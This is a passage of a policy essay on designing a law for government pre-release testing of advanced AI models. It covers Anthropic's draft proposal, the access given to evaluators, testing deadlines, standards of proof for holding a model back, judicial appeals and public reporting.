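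Evaluators inside the company could watch this period. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and says the company has begun working with them. But Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published account of its safety work. A company may have good reasons to hide some details, but if it alone decides which ones, the public benefits much less from the evaluator's independence.

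### What a workable law would have to settle

The trigger determines which models the law covers. A sensible law could use computing power, which officials can measure in advance, to decide which models developers must submit. It could then use test results to decide which ones officials may hold back. The law should cover public release as well as internal use of models above a certain level of ability.

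The time limit should start when testers receive a working model close to the final version, so that a developer can't use up the testing period with an early version. Thirty days would be long enough for automated tests and some expert work. If the testers miss the deadline, the developer should normally be free to launch. A law could allow one extension for a specific finding, but not because the institute is short of staff.

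Anthropic's draft sets a standard of proof that could be almost impossible to meet before release. The word "imminent" seems to require evidence that someone is about to build a weapon. Tests can rarely provide that, though they can show that a model is able to help someone build one. A two-stage standard would work better. Officials could hold a model for two weeks if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a severe risk. To hold it longer, they would need to show that the risk was probable, given the planned safeguards.

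The same division would help with appeals. The agency could impose the first hold itself, then need a judge's approval to extend it. If officials had to win in court before acting, a dangerous model might already be public by the time they won. But a developer that could go to court only after the agency acted might lose months of sales because of a mistake. The judge would need security clearance and independent technical advice, because a developer can't properly challenge a secret test result if nobody outside the agency can examine it.

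The agency has to wait to publish its reasons for a hold when the details would help an attacker, but it doesn't need to keep the hold secret. It could name the model, the type of risk and the date the hold ends, then publish its reasons once the developer has fixed the problem. It should also report each year how many models it tested, how many it held back, and how many of those decisions a court overturned.
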